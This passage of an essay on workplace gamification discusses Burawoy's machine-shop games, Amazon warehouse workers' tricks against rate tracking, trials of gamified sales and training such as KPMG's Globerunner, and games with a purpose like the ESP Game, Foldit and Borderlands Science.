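Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the operators' output with different things. Making out kept output below what they could have produced, and some people on Roy's night shift worked for less than half the shift. But it also raised output above what they had to produce to keep their wage and their job. The workers largely decided where output fell between those two levels, but they controlled only their pace. Management still set the standard for each job and could re-time it. Burawoy himself did not think that shop-floor culture worked only in the firm's favour. In *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, he said that the world workers create to make up for the deprivations of work explains both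 how they submit and how they resist.

### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

The machine-shop games depended on managers knowing little about how workers made the pieces. Cheon and Erickson looked for work games in Amazon's fulfilment centres, where software records nearly every action. These warehouses are a leading example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers.

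Cheon began the two-year study in September 2020 by reading three online communities run by the workers, and later spent at least twenty hours a week in them during two two-month periods. She also interviewed 16 workers, none of them managers, for an average of 81 minutes each. They worked at 16 different centres in 12 US states and had been there for six months to five years. Cheon had no direct access to the warehouses, and many of the people she approached turned her down or suspected she worked for Amazon. Since people who join such forums probably know more tricks than their colleagues do, the study is better evidence of what the tricks are than of how many people use them.

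Every item, shelf and container in a centre has a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. Workers scan their badges to log in, and the system then times the gaps between scans. It uses these times to calculate each worker's "rate" in units per hour and displays it on a screen at the workstation. According to forum posts, the standard for new pickers was a little over 200 units an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. One interviewee said managers counted even 99.6% of the required rate as underperforming without a good excuse.

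A long gap between scans counts as "time off task". After roughly three to five minutes, the worker has to explain the gap to a manager, and one interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Some gaps are not the worker's fault, as when a scanner logs somebody out. The manager can clear the record but does not have to, so it helps to be on good terms with them. One man did not know the system was counting his packages until managers told him his rate during his first week.

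Workers call their ways of beating the system "tricks". A picker whose next items are too far apart can log out, wait five minutes for the system to give the route to someone else, then log back in and probably get a better one. A worker with a laptop cart and a printer can print the barcodes for the shelves and the items and scan them all on the spot, which workers call "virtual picking". A worker shelving ten copies of a book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten in at once. Workers can also start with small items like chocolate bars, which raises their rate enough to allow for a heavy popcorn machine later, much as an operator's kitty does.

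Other tricks gain time. Pickers open a menu screen before going to the bathroom, because the system does not count the minutes while the menu is showing. Friends at neighbouring stations scan items for each other so that nobody's gap between scans gets too long. Breaks run from one scan to the next, so some people prepare two items, then scan one as the break begins and the other when they return.

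Cheon and Erickson divide the tricks into three forms of resistance. In *active consent-resistance*, workers accept the aim of keeping up their rate but get around the system that measures it. Most of the tricks are of this type, including virtual picking and fitting a bathroom trip into the two or three minutes before the system registers time off task. In *passive consent-resistance*, workers break a rule and try not to get noticed, for instance by keeping up their rate while sitting on a case of water at a workstation, where breaks are forbidden. In *non-consenting resistance*, workers refuse to play, and hide in the restroom or clock in from somewhere else with an app that fakes their location.

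The boundaries are not very firm, since faking a location beats the system much as printing a barcode does. The tricks may also not be games in Suits's sense, because virtual picking removes an obstacle, the walk to the shelf. If the rate were a game, this would be cheating at it. Perhaps the real game is the contest with the system, and one worker explained the book trick with obvious pride, but the interviews are clearer evidence of ingenuity than of play. Another worker disliked seeing a fluctuating number all day because of the pressure it created.

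Cheon and Erickson argue that most tricks suit management because they keep productivity rates high. That was more clearly true of making out, where the pieces in the kitty were real and the firm eventually got them. Some of the warehouse tricks may raise the recorded rate by more than they raise output. Someone still has to pick an awkward route after another worker dodges it, and scanning one book ten times does not make the other nine easier to shelve. The tricks can also hurt a colleague, because whoever gets the abandoned route has a slower path and a worse rate. Burawoy's point about conflict between workers applies here too, even though the two may never meet.

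Castoriadis's reading fits the warehouses less well, because Cheon and Erickson found little sign of collective action there. The pace and the isolated workstations left few chances to talk, so workers shared their tricks online and mostly used them alone. A picker can gain a few minutes with these tricks but has no say over the rate. The study describes nothing like the machinists' agreed ceiling, which had given them some protection against management raising the standard.

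### Whose game it is

Cheon and Erickson distinguish work games from gamification, which companies introduce to serve their productivity aims. Amazon's Dragon Duel is gamification and virtual picking is a work game, although both use the same scans. They differ in who sets the goal, who can change the rules and who sees the score.

| | Making out | Warehouse tricks | A game the employer installs |
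|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The firm sets 100%, and operators choose their own targets up to the ceiling | Amazon sets the rate, and workers choose whether to play for speed or for spare minutes | The employer, unless it lets players choose |
| Who can change the rules? | Management can re-time a job, and operators enforce the ceiling | Amazon can change the software, and workers look for new tricks | The employer |
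| Who sees the score? | Management sees the pieces handed in, but not the kitty | Managers see the rate, but not always how the worker achieved it | The employer, and anyone it chooses to show |

Even the workers' own games depend on the employer's measure. Without the piece rate, there would have been no making out. The workers added a margin that management could not see, which let them smooth out bad days or rest. An automatic counter on every machine would have ended the kitty, because the firm would have known that the 26 extra pieces were made on Tuesday. An employer's game usually needs this kind of record to award points, so it can easily remove the hidden margin that workers' own games rely on.

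An employer could still copy parts of making out by letting people choose their own targets, keeping their scores private and guaranteeing their pay on bad days. It would also have to promise not to raise the standard when people beat it, and workers may not believe that. Roy's workmates held back on their best days because they expected management to raise the standard.

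## Does gamifying a job raise output and enjoyment when it is tried?

Burawoy's machinists consented to a game that had developed on their own shop floor. In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard (2013) asked whether employees would also consent to a game imposed by managers, and whether it would make them happier or more productive. Happiness and productivity need separate answers because a game can improve one without improving the other.

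### A basketball game for a sales force

Mollick and Rothbard ran their field experiment at a technology start-up that sold discounted deals from local businesses. Its salespeople were 25 years old on average and had worked there for about six months. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's publication, the researchers emailed 448 of them about an 18-day experiment. They apparently analysed a smaller sample, which strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* puts at 242.

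One group of salespeople played a basketball-themed sales game made by professional designers. A deal with a customer who came through the company's website was a "layup", and a deal that began with a cold call was a "jump shot", worth more points. Players scored for a team, big screens showed the standings, and random daily bonuses helped lagging teams catch up. The winners got champagne but no money, because Mollick thought cash would reward people for playing the game rather than doing their jobs. Another group saw a leaderboard without the rest of the game, and the remaining salespeople had neither.

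The game did not raise sales performance. Employees who embraced it felt better about work than before, while those who did not felt worse and performed slightly worse too. Mollick suggested that salespeople in such a firm may already be too motivated for a game to add much. Rothbard argued that better moods bring benefits later, and cited other research linking them to better customer service, but the experiment lasted only 18 days, so it could not show later benefits.

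The researchers measured consent by asking people whether they followed the game closely, understood its rules and thought it was fair. They assigned the game at random but could not assign consent that way. Someone who is selling well and likes the company will probably find it easier to call a game fair, so some of the difference in mood may come from differences like these and not from consent. Tastes also seem to matter. According to a passage quoted in Commerce Lab's *How a Wharton School research paper's findings on gamification got completely warped*, the best predictor of consent is being "immersed in non-work worlds".

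In a follow-up experiment, about 150 students had to play a game but could choose between two themes, orcs against wizards or farming, with the same rules and goals. The researchers gave some students the theme they had turned down, and those students reported paying less attention. This is better evidence that choice matters, because the researchers controlled who got their choice. But the students chose only the theme and could not decline to play, which is the option an employee who dislikes a game would most want.

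### Contests that staff did not ask for

strategy+business' *Are we having fun (at work) yet?* (2021) reports a much worse result from a call centre, where sales fell by nearly 40% in the week after a one-day contest. The figure comes from an experiment by Hammedi, Leclercq and colleagues, in *Uncovering the dark side of gamification at work*. Managers advertised the contest with posters and personal messages, and the best sellers won lottery tickets. The researchers tracked the weekly calls and sales of 94 agents from two weeks before the contest to two weeks after it.

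Before the contest, agents answered an average of 158 calls in one week and 151 in the next, and made about 14 sales in each. In the week after the contest, they answered 38 fewer calls, a drop of a quarter. The paper's estimates imply that they also made about five fewer sales, a drop of roughly 35%. In the second week after the contest, calls were down by 62, or about 40%.

This is a large drop to follow one day of lottery tickets, but without a control group the study cannot show that the contest caused it. Agents can answer only the calls that customers make, so a quiet fortnight, or one when many agents were on holiday, would produce the same figures as a demoralised staff. Some agents may also have closed their easiest sales on the day of the contest. The steady figures beforehand make a coincidence less likely, but they cover only two weeks. The 40% figure is too uncertain to use for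 planning.

The same team also ran one-day contests in a sports retail chain, this time with a control group that had no contest. Employees competed individually or as store teams to serve the most customers, and the best performers won money. The researchers varied whether people won or lost. Two hundred employees then rated, on five-point scales, their satisfaction, their engagement, how well they served customers and how willing they were to take part in such games.

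The harm depended on willingness. The estimated effect of a contest on job satisfaction was

effect = −1.40 + 0.38 × willingness

Satisfaction was about one point lower for the least willing employees (a score of 1) and half a point higher for the most willing (a score of 5), with no effect at a score of about 3.7. The harm was statistically reliable only for people who scored 2.67 or less. Less satisfied employees were less engaged, and less engaged employees gave lower ratings to their own service. It made no difference whether people won or lost, or whether they competed or cooperated. Each extra point on the scale for getting on with colleagues went with 0.59 points more satisfaction.

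These results have weaknesses too. Employees rated their own service, so the experiment did not measure output. Those who had just been through a contest they hated may have described themselves as unwilling because they hated it. strategy+business reports that the whole control group worked in one store, so an unusually good manager there could account for some of the difference.

The team's interviews give a better idea of why contests go wrong. They talked to 21 agents and five team leaders at two call-centre companies that ran regular sales contests and expected everyone to take part. In ten interviews, people described the contests as stressful because poor results could cost them their jobs. People described good experiences in only three. Many thought their job was to solve customers' problems, but the contests rewarded sales. "I am not playing. I am not a competitor. I do my job,"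 one agent said. Another said that colleagues had cheated to win, which caused conflict in the team. One manager guessed that about ten agents in a team of 60 liked the contests.

Jerry Chen heard similar complaints while interviewing 16 people for a master's thesis at Concordia University in Montreal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Know your organization before investing in gamification, study finds* (2026). The interviewees, about 60% of them managers, had experienced gamification at organisations in China, Taiwan and Canada with at least 1,000 employees. People in the semiconductor industry said that a game could help them relax but also added to an already heavy workload, especially when it came with performance scores. Staff who had a say in the game felt less forced to play. Sixteen interviews can suggest why games build pressure and backfire, but not how often they do.

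### A training game at KPMG

The largest gains came from a game that did not change the job itself. The professional services firm KPMG wanted its staff to know more about its services so they would spot more opportunities to sell them. It built an optional app called Globerunner, in which employees designed a character and raced around the world by answering questions about the firm. Correct answers earned travel points, and mini-games unlocked new levels. According to Fortune (2023), other large employers, including Walmart and Coca-Cola, have also offered training in game form.

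Ryan Buell, Wei Cai and Tatiana Sandino studied the app's effects in 24 KPMG offices over 29 months. The firm introduced it to the offices at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare offices that had the app with those still waiting for it. Harvard Business Review's *Does Gamified Training Get Results?* (2023) reports that the fees an office collected rose by more than 25%, its number of clients by up to 16% and its opportunities from new clients by up to 22%.

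Columbia Business School's *Playing for Excellence?* reports that fees rose by 35.8% in one version of its statistical model and 27.1% in the other. It reports the gains in clients and new opportunities for only one version, so the fee result is better supported. Still, a gap of nearly nine percentage points between two reasonable models shows how imprecise an estimate from 24 offices is. Even the lower figure seems very large for a quiz about a firm's own services.

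The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the information in it. Offices with Globerunner got both a game and a lot of new information about what KPMG sells, while the other offices got neither. If the firm had emailed the same facts to everyone, fees might have risen as well. KPMG's *Playing for success* (2018) reports that awareness of the firm's capabilities improved by 24% in the first twelve months of the global rollout, which is consistent with the information causing much of the rise in fees. The game may have contributed by getting people to read the information.

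Fees rose by 16% more in offices where more staff signed up, and did so sooner, than elsewhere, and by up to 19% more where more leaders took part. KPMG did not assign participation at random, so the offices where fees rose more may simply have had keener staff and more relaxed leaders. Still, leaders' participation plausibly matters, because Buell said that employees wonder whether they are really allowed to play at work, and a partner who plays at a desk shows them that they are.

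The evidence on enjoyment is thinner. Christian Gossan, the KPMG director who led the project, told Harvard Business Review that 83% of employees said they enjoyed playing. That is the firm's own figure, and it doesn't show whether they liked their jobs any better. Gossan also said about one employee in 10,000 becomes a compulsive user each year, and that the firm has to step in.

Globerunner avoids a problem that the sales contests had. Its points reward correct quiz answers, so employees who chase them learn more about the firm and don't have to push customers into purchases to win. Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks predicts trouble when a reward is tied to one measurable part of the job, but Globerunner's points were not tied to any of the work with clients.

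### Points, badges, leaderboards and stories

Most workplace games combine several elements, so trials of them cannot show which ones matter. Banuri, Danková and Keefer (2024), in *An Experimental Test of Gaming Incentives*, tested the elements separately in a laboratory. They gave 362 students at the University of East Anglia the dull task of using a code to turn numbers into five-letter words. Everyone did one two-minute round and could then choose to do up to 13 more. The researchers counted the extra rounds.

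Most groups of students received a flat £4 however many words they decoded. Some of these groups also got one of four game elements: points that grew faster with each correct word in a row, badges from bronze to titanium, a leaderboard that privately showed students their rank among 75 earlier participants, or short stories in which each decoded word filled a gap. Other students got all four elements. Two more groups earned 3.6 pence for each correct word instead of the flat wage, and one of them also got all the game elements.

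| Condition | Extra rounds chosen | Extra minutes | Difference from flat pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay alone | 0.88 | 1.8 | |
| Flat pay and points | 1.12 | 2.2 | Could be chance |
| Flat pay and badges | 1.36 | 2.7 | Could be chance |
| Flat pay and leaderboard | 1.38 | 2.8 | Borderline |
| Flat pay and story | 1.70 | 3.4 | Borderline |
| Flat pay and all four | 1.90 | 3.8 | Clear |
| Piece rate alone | 10.45 | 20.9 | Clear |
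| Piece rate and all four | 10.38 | 20.8 | Clear |

All four game elements together doubled the extra work, but this added only two minutes. The piece rate added about 19 minutes and cost almost nothing, since students on it earned £4.15 on average. Adding the game to the piece rate made no difference. Banuri and colleagues conclude that game elements help when pay gives people little reason to try, but add nothing when it gives them a strong reason. Their evidence for this contrast is inconclusive, because half or more of the students on the piece rate did all 13 extra rounds, which left little room for a game to help, and the difference between the game's effects under the two kinds of pay could be chance.

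The piece rate was not much larger than the three cents a question that backfired in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, but students could earn it about every fifteen seconds, and the flat-pay group had no reason to continue except interest. Students in another version of the experiment, who were not told how many words they had decoded, did about as much as those who got a running count. This is some evidence against the idea that feedback motivates by itself.

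Game elements did not clearly make the decoding more enjoyable for the students. On a questionnaire at the end, their ratings of how interesting and enjoyable the task was hardly differed between groups, with a hint of a rise only in the group that had both the piece rate and the game. The story seemed to help mainly students who found the task dull, while those who already liked it did about as much without one. That finding is exploratory and rests on small groups, but it suggests that an employer would gain more by adding a story to dull work such as invoice matching than to nursing.

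Elisa Mekler and colleagues had earlier tested points, levels and leaderboards on people labelling images. The game elements led people to do more but did not change how much they enjoyed the task for its own sake. So worthless points do not seem to reduce people's interest in a task the way money did in Deci's experiments, at least over one short session, but they don't make a dull task interesting either.

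### Rankings at work

Leaderboards have been studied for longer than the rest of gamification, because economists have researched what happens when employers tell workers how they rank. Field studies that Banuri and colleagues cite found opposite effects. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Mareike Nossol found that warehouse workers on piece rates became more productive, and stayed that way, when their employer started telling them their rank, even though their jobs and pay did not depend on it. In Iwan Barankay's three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople, those who no longer saw their rank sold about a tenth more than those who did.

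Some people learn from a ranking that they are doing better than they thought and others that they are doing worse, so its effect on the average worker can go either way. Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez found that leaders in sales contests eased off as their lead grew, while those behind kept trying until the gap became very large. This is a good reason for the basketball game to give lagging teams bonuses. The form of pay may also matter, since Eriksson and colleagues found that performance feedback raised effort in contests for a prize but not under piece rates. That does not fit the warehouse result, though the warehouse workers had been in their jobs for much longer than an experiment lasts.

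Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist, told Knowledge at Wharton that people will aim for the top of a leaderboard even if nobody tells them to. In one of his studies, a leaderboard rewarded time and effort in an online course, and people came back more often, spent longer on the course and learned more as a result. Like KPMG's quiz, this leaderboard rewarded something that almost anyone could do more of, whereas a sales ranking also reflects talent and luck.

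### What pooled studies can show about employees

Sailer and Homner's 2019 meta-analysis, *The Gamification of Learning*, pooled experiments that compared gamified teaching with ordinary teaching. Gamification improved knowledge by 0.49 standard deviations (19 studies), motivation by 0.36 (16 studies) and behaviour, such as skills, by 0.25 (9 studies). The effect on knowledge means that the average learner in a gamified course would know more than about 69% of learners in an ordinary one.

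When Sailer and Homner looked only at the more rigorous studies, the gain in knowledge remained, but the gains in motivation and behaviour were less stable. Games with a fictional world, and games that combined competition with collaboration, changed behaviour the most.

Most of these learners were in schools and universities, so the results apply more to a firm's training courses than to its daily work. A game that gets students to practise more helps them learn, which is why they took the course, whereas a call-centre agent's extra sales benefit the employer and may earn the agent only a pen. The results make KPMG's gains from training more believable, but they give no reason to expect similar gains from points for picking, selling or answering calls.

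Reviews of workplace studies have had much less evidence to draw on. *The role of games and gamification in business and training* (Reuter, Dias and Souza, 2025) covers 56 studies of games in business that met its criteria and were published from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 38 reported data, and only four were randomised trials. One of the four had 60 participants. Another used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Hammedi and colleagues describe it as a study of environmental attitudes and behaviour, so it provides little evidence about job performance.

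Reuter and colleagues gave 24 of the 38 studies top marks for quality, but they used a checklist with different standards for each type of study. A study without random assignment can score as highly as a randomised trial, so a top mark doesn't mean that a study could show what caused its results.

### Whether the effects last

People often perk up when something changes at work and then get used to it. This novelty effect can make a short trial misleading. Suppose a game raises sales by 10% in its first month, and the gain halves every month after that. A trial lasting a few weeks would show a gain of close to 10%, but the average over the first year would be less than 2%. If the firm spent more than this gain on software and prizes, it would lose money despite the successful trial.

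One team leader told Hammedi and colleagues that agents might stop finding contests motivating once they were a normal part of the job, and another said that people tire when a contest goes on too long. IÉSEG's *Winning every time! How to reinforce the benefits of gamification* advises managers who repeat a game to vary the rewards and the measures used to award them, for example by counting salespeople's daily steps as well as their sales. This may keep the game fresh, but each new measure of this kind makes the game less about the work.

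One person Chen interviewed had taken part in workplace games for ten years and still found them interesting. Staff there helped design a different game every year and gave feedback when it ended. This is one person's account, but it suggests that helping with the design may have mattered as much to staff as the variety.

Most of KPMG's gains appeared in the second or third quarter after an office got Globerunner, and Cai wrote in an article carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, that performance was still rising more than a year after launch. This does not look like a novelty effect, which should be strongest at the start. Training has an advantage here over a game that has to motivate people every day, because people keep what they learn from a quiz even when they are bored with it.

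The effects of recognition can also last. *Power and Pitfalls of Gamification* reports that volunteer Wikipedia editors who received awards in an experiment by Jana Gallus were 20% more likely than other volunteers to contribute again the next month, and 13% more likely to be active a year later. But nobody paid these editors or told them to compete, and they could leave at any time, so they were unlikely to see an award as an attempt to control them.

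### When games helped, and what nobody has tested

The trials measured different things over very different periods.

| Trial | Output | Enjoyment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball game for salespeople | No gain, and slightly worse without consent | Better mood with consent, worse without | 18 days |
| Call-centre contest | Calls and sales fell, but there was no control group | Not measured | One day, with two weeks of follow-up |
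| Store contests | Measured only by employees' own ratings | Less satisfaction among the unwilling | One day |
| KPMG training game | Fees up by 27% to 36% | 83% enjoyed the game, by the firm's own figure | 29 months |
| Decoding task, flat pay | About two more minutes of work with all four elements | No clear change | Under half an hour |
| Decoding task, piece rate | No gain | A slight rise at most | Under half an hour |

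Output rose when the game taught people something useful, or when the task was dull and pay gave them no reason to continue. It stayed flat when people already had strong reasons to work hard. The harm fell mostly on people who did not want to play, and the interviews suggest that this harm is worse when losing could threaten their jobs or when the score rewards something they do not regard as their job.

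KPMG's game and the call-centre contest differ in nearly all these respects at once. The game was voluntary, had no bearing on anyone's job and taught staff something, while the contest had none of these advantages. A firm that changed its sales contest only by making it optional could therefore not be sure of better results. The simplest way to test how much the freedom to refuse matters would be to make a work game optional in some randomly chosen teams and compulsory in others, which none of these trials did. The experiment would also need to follow the people who refused, because managers may notice who they are.

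Effects over several years are almost unknown. Barankay's trial lasted three years, but it tested a ranking, not a whole game. Cai said that KPMG's gains persisted long after the rollout, but by then no offices were still waiting for Globerunner, so there was no comparison group. Hardly anyone has measured whether staff in gamified jobs stay longer, make more mistakes or burn out. None of these experiments compared a game with a redesign of the work, such as letting one claims handler handle a claim from start to finish.

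The trials also tested only limited versions of the idea that work could become indistinguishable from a game. The start-up's salespeople still made cold calls all day, and the baskets on their screens did not change the calls. Critics call this kind of game layer "chocolate-covered broccoli". The trials don't show whether a job whose main activity was worth playing would do much better or be too inefficient for any employer to want.

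## Can productive work be hidden inside a real game?

In a few games, called games with a purpose, people play for fun and the main activity produces something useful, such as labels for images. These games come closer than any sales leaderboard to passing the tests of experience and activity. The best-known ones had unpaid players, so they are better evidence of which work fits inside a game than of what would happen if an employer paid people to play.

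### Labels from strangers

In 2003 no computer program could reliably tell what a picture showed, and paying people to label pictures was slow and expensive. Von Ahn and Dabbish at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to get the labels for free, which they described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*.

Their ESP Game paired strangers at random and showed both of them the same picture. Neither could see what the other typed, and their only instructions were to "think like each other" and type the same word. Suppose the picture shows a dog on a beach. One player types "sand" and then "dog", while the other types "puppy", "beach" and "dog". Because both typed "dog", they score points and move on to the next picture. Each pair had two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 pictures, with a large bonus for all 15.

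The players wanted points, and their matching answers gave the researchers the label "dog" for the picture. They were strangers who could not talk and shared only the picture, so a word they both thought of probably described it.

In Suits's terms, the ESP Game's ban on talking is an unnecessary obstacle, since two people could most easily type the same word by asking each other. But the ban also served as quality control, and the labels would be worthless without it. Couriers who delivered parcels with golf clubs, by contrast, would waste their employer's time, because the obstacle that makes the game doesn't improve the delivery.

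Taboo words worked in the same way. Once a pair had agreed on "dog", the next pair to see that picture had to agree on a different word, perhaps "beach" or "spaniel". This made the game harder and the labels more specific.

Players could still cheat if thousands of them agreed on a website to type "a" for every picture. They would all score, and the labels would be useless. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, and then to replace many of the partners with recordings of earlier players, who knew nothing of the plot. They could also have required several pairs to agree on a label, though at first they required only one.

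In four months, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 pictures. More than 80% played on more than one day, and 33 played for over 50 hours. A reporter for Science News found the game hard to stop and kept hoping to climb the list of top players. It therefore seems to have passed the test of experience for at least some people.

The labels were good too, though the checks were small. Fifteen people who had not played looked at the labels for 20 pictures. They said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that fewer than 2% had nothing to do with the picture. Another 15 people wrote their own words for 20 pictures, and the three most common words for each picture were always among the game's labels.

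According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 to improve its image search and closed its version in September 2011, the same month the original ended. AI models now routinely label pictures and write whole paragraphs about them. Von Ahn and Dabbish thought a program that could label images was a more important goal than their game, and suggested using the game's labels to train one.

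### Folding proteins

Foldit is much more demanding to play. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to know because it largely determines what the protein does. David Baker's team at the University of Washington used to search for these shapes using volunteers' home computers. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalled that volunteers watched the folding on a screen saver and wrote in to say that they could do better. The team released Foldit in 2008 to let them try.

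A player starts with a badly folded protein and can pull it, twist parts of it, or run automatic tools called "shake" and "wiggle" that tidy it up. The score rises as the protein's computed energy falls, because the natural shape nearly always has the lowest energy. The computer can therefore score any shape immediately, without a second player, but it cannot easily find the natural shape, because even a small protein can bend in about a thousand ways at once.

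Cooper, Khatib and Treuille (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, credited more than 57,000 players with generating their data. They compared the players' best answers with those of Rosetta, the team's own program, on ten proteins whose structures had not been published. The players did better on five and about as well on three. On the other two, Rosetta came closer but was still badly wrong.

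In one of the five, two strands of the protein were in the wrong order. Swapping them meant unravelling much of the structure and losing points for some time before the score recovered. Rosetta tried a few partial swaps but dropped them because they scored badly, while the best player carried on despite the falling score. Only 8% of players managed the swap, but the researchers needed only one good answer, and the failed attempts did no harm.

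The magazine GOOD credits Foldit players with working out the structure of an enzyme from the AIDS virus in 2011, but the enzyme came from a monkey virus (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011, *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*). Players also designed new proteins. According to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, Foldit's developers made 146 of the players' best designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded properly.

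AI now does Foldit's original task, predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold dominated a blind test in 2020 and has since produced more than 200 million predictions, each in minutes or hours. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team because the job was largely done, though researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes. Foldit had a small part in this. *Congrats to the 3 Nobel Prize in Chemistry winners*, by Foldit staff member beta_helix, quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who played the game as a young researcher and was struck by how far human intuition could go.

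Foldit was still running new puzzles in April 2026, and its players now repair mistakes in published molecular structures. This matters to AI too, because programs like AlphaFold learn from those structures. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025), players received 58 poor structures and submitted about 80,000 solutions to each. For 43 of the structures, running repair software on the winning solution gave better overall quality than running it on the published version. The players' versions were chemically more plausible but on the whole fitted the experimental data no better. Some winners had used only scripts and automatic tools, so software may soon take over part of this work too.

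### A puzzle inside a shooting game

Most science games attract people who already like science, but players came to the commercial shooting game *Borderlands 3* to fight and collect loot. In April 2020 its makers added Borderlands Science, a puzzle that was real research, played on an arcade machine in the laboratory of one of the game's characters.

The research was about bacteria from the human gut. To work out how bacteria are related, biologists line up the same gene from different species so that matching letters fall in the same column. Genes gain and lose letters over time, so biologists have to add gaps. For example, AGT must be written as A-GT to line up with ACGT. This is hard to do for a million sequences at once.

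Each sequence appears in the game as a pile of coloured bricks, with one colour for each letter. The player pushes bricks up by inserting a limited number of gaps, and scores when bricks match a guide at the side. To move on, the player must reach a score set by a simple algorithm. According to *The Making of Borderlands Science*, the programmers began by copying Phylo, an earlier science game about the same problem, and found it too complex and too long. The designers wanted opening levels that people could finish in under a minute.

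By May 2023, 4.45 million players had visited the machine. Over four million of them finished the ten-minute tutorial and at least one real puzzle, and together they solved more than 135 million puzzles, according to *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* (Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues, 2024). Jérôme Waldispühl, the senior scientist on both games, told PC Gamer that Borderlands Science collected five times as much data in half a day as Phylo had in ten years.

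A single solution was of little use. An average of 43 people solved each puzzle, and the researchers threw out about two-thirds of the solutions because they scored too low or differed too much from what most players did. They treated the rest as votes on how to correct an alignment made by a computer. They then built a family tree of the bacteria from the corrected alignment and measured its distance from a trusted reference tree. The players' tree scored 48, while trees from standard programs and a simple algorithm scored between 65 and 87 (lower is better).

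That is a clear win, but the reference tree is itself an estimate. Another test measured how well the players' tree linked gut bacteria to people's health and habits, compared with the best available method, which adds new sequences to an existing tree. The players' tree gave the statistically stronger result on 13 of 74 characteristics and the weaker one on 10, which is close to a draw.

The team has since trained AI agents to copy the players' strategies, and found that an algorithm given human solutions did better than one learning alone. As of 2024, AI had not replaced the players, who were helping to train it. The arcade machine may disappear before AI can replace them. Mobalytics' *'Borderlands Science' Seemingly Cut From Borderlands 4, Or So It's Assumed* (2026) reports that the developers apparently planned a version for that game and dropped it before launch.

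### What the work has to be like

Unlike employees, players leave when they are bored, have no training except the tutorial, and lose without consequences. Work can therefore be hidden inside a game only if it meets certain conditions.

Because players leave, the work has to split into small pieces that do not depend on each other. A pair of players in the ESP Game produced a label about every 15 seconds. Foldit puzzles are larger and stay open for a week, but a player who gives up doesn't disrupt the others, because each works on a separate copy.

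Because players are untrained strangers, their answers have to be checked, and checking must take less effort than the work itself. Agreement, computed energy and voting all do this automatically. Checking was harder in Foldit's drug-design puzzles. *Drugit* reports that players proposed several thousand molecules over ten rounds, but a panel of experts had to sift them and chemists had to make and test the best. One molecule bound to its target as the player had intended. This shows that the idea can work, but the experts remained the bottleneck.

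Some wrong answers will always get through, so the work must be able to tolerate errors. Having several players vote on each answer reduces those errors. Suppose each player gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If nine players answer independently and the majority decides, the answer is wrong only about 2% of the time. Using nine people per question is cheap with volunteers, but an employer would have to pay all nine. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that most people make, such as taking a wolf for a dog.

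Adding game elements to work can introduce errors. *The gamification of work* (Morschheuser and Hamari, 2018) reviews gamified crowdsourcing, in which organisations give small tasks to a large online crowd and add game elements to keep people interested. It cites an experiment in which people marked out objects in images, and the gamified version produced worse results than the plain one. Morschheuser and Hamari suspected that fun can make people take a task less seriously.

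Finally, no single player can sensibly be held responsible for the result, because players can quit partway through and lose nothing by being wrong.

### Three ordinary jobs

Few jobs meet all of these conditions.

| | Nursing on a ward | Bookkeeping | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it split into small pieces? | Some tasks do, but the patient is one person | Mostly, one receipt or payment at a time | Mostly, one post at a time |
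| Is checking cheap? | Rarely, since a second nurse must see the patient | Partly, because totals must balance, but a balanced entry can still be in the wrong account | Partly, by voting, though a crowd may miss a joke or a coded threat |
| Are errors tolerable? | Often not | Yes, if someone catches them before the accounts are final | For spam, but not for threats or child abuse |
| Can nobody in particular be responsible? | No, the nurse is | No, somebody has to sign the accounts | Players could avoid it, but the platform could not |

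Almost none of nursing can be hidden inside a game. A hospital could make a game of labelling photographs of pressure sores to train software, but nurses would still have to reposition patients to prevent the sores.

Bookkeeping looks more promising because matching payments to invoices is already a kind of puzzle, but a firm can't show its customers' records to four million strangers. Its own staff would have to play. If three people matched each payment and an accountant settled any disagreement, the firm would be paying three people to do what one does now.

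Content moderation is the job that fits best inside a game, but it would make the game that the fewest people want to play. The ESP Game took its pictures at random from the web, and some were pornographic. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested a separate children's version that would show only pictures whose labels were all safe. A moderation game would consist largely of the pictures that such a filter removes.

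Work that fits inside a game is often also work that AI can learn. A learning program needs many small examples and an easy way to tell good answers from bad, and the designers of a game with a purpose have to supply both. Players may then produce the data that makes them unnecessary, as ESP players could have done. AI can also learn the work without the players' data, as AlphaFold did by training mainly on structures that laboratories had measured. If this pattern holds, the jobs that are easiest to hide inside a game will tend to be ones that employers soon don't need people to do.

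### Is it unpaid labour?

The ESP Game gave its makers accurate labels "without having to pay anyone for the labor", as Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* put it. Critics call this "playbour", play that is also unpaid labour for someone else's benefit. Sicart (2021), in *Playful Capitalism, or Play as an Instrument of Capital*, applied the criticism to Quick, Draw!, a Google game in which people sketch objects for a neural network to guess. Google used the drawings to train machine-learning models. Sicart argued that play is especially useful here because players accept rules voluntarily and do not ask what the rules are for outside the game. Work disguised as play therefore feels like a choice, and people don't think to ask for wages.

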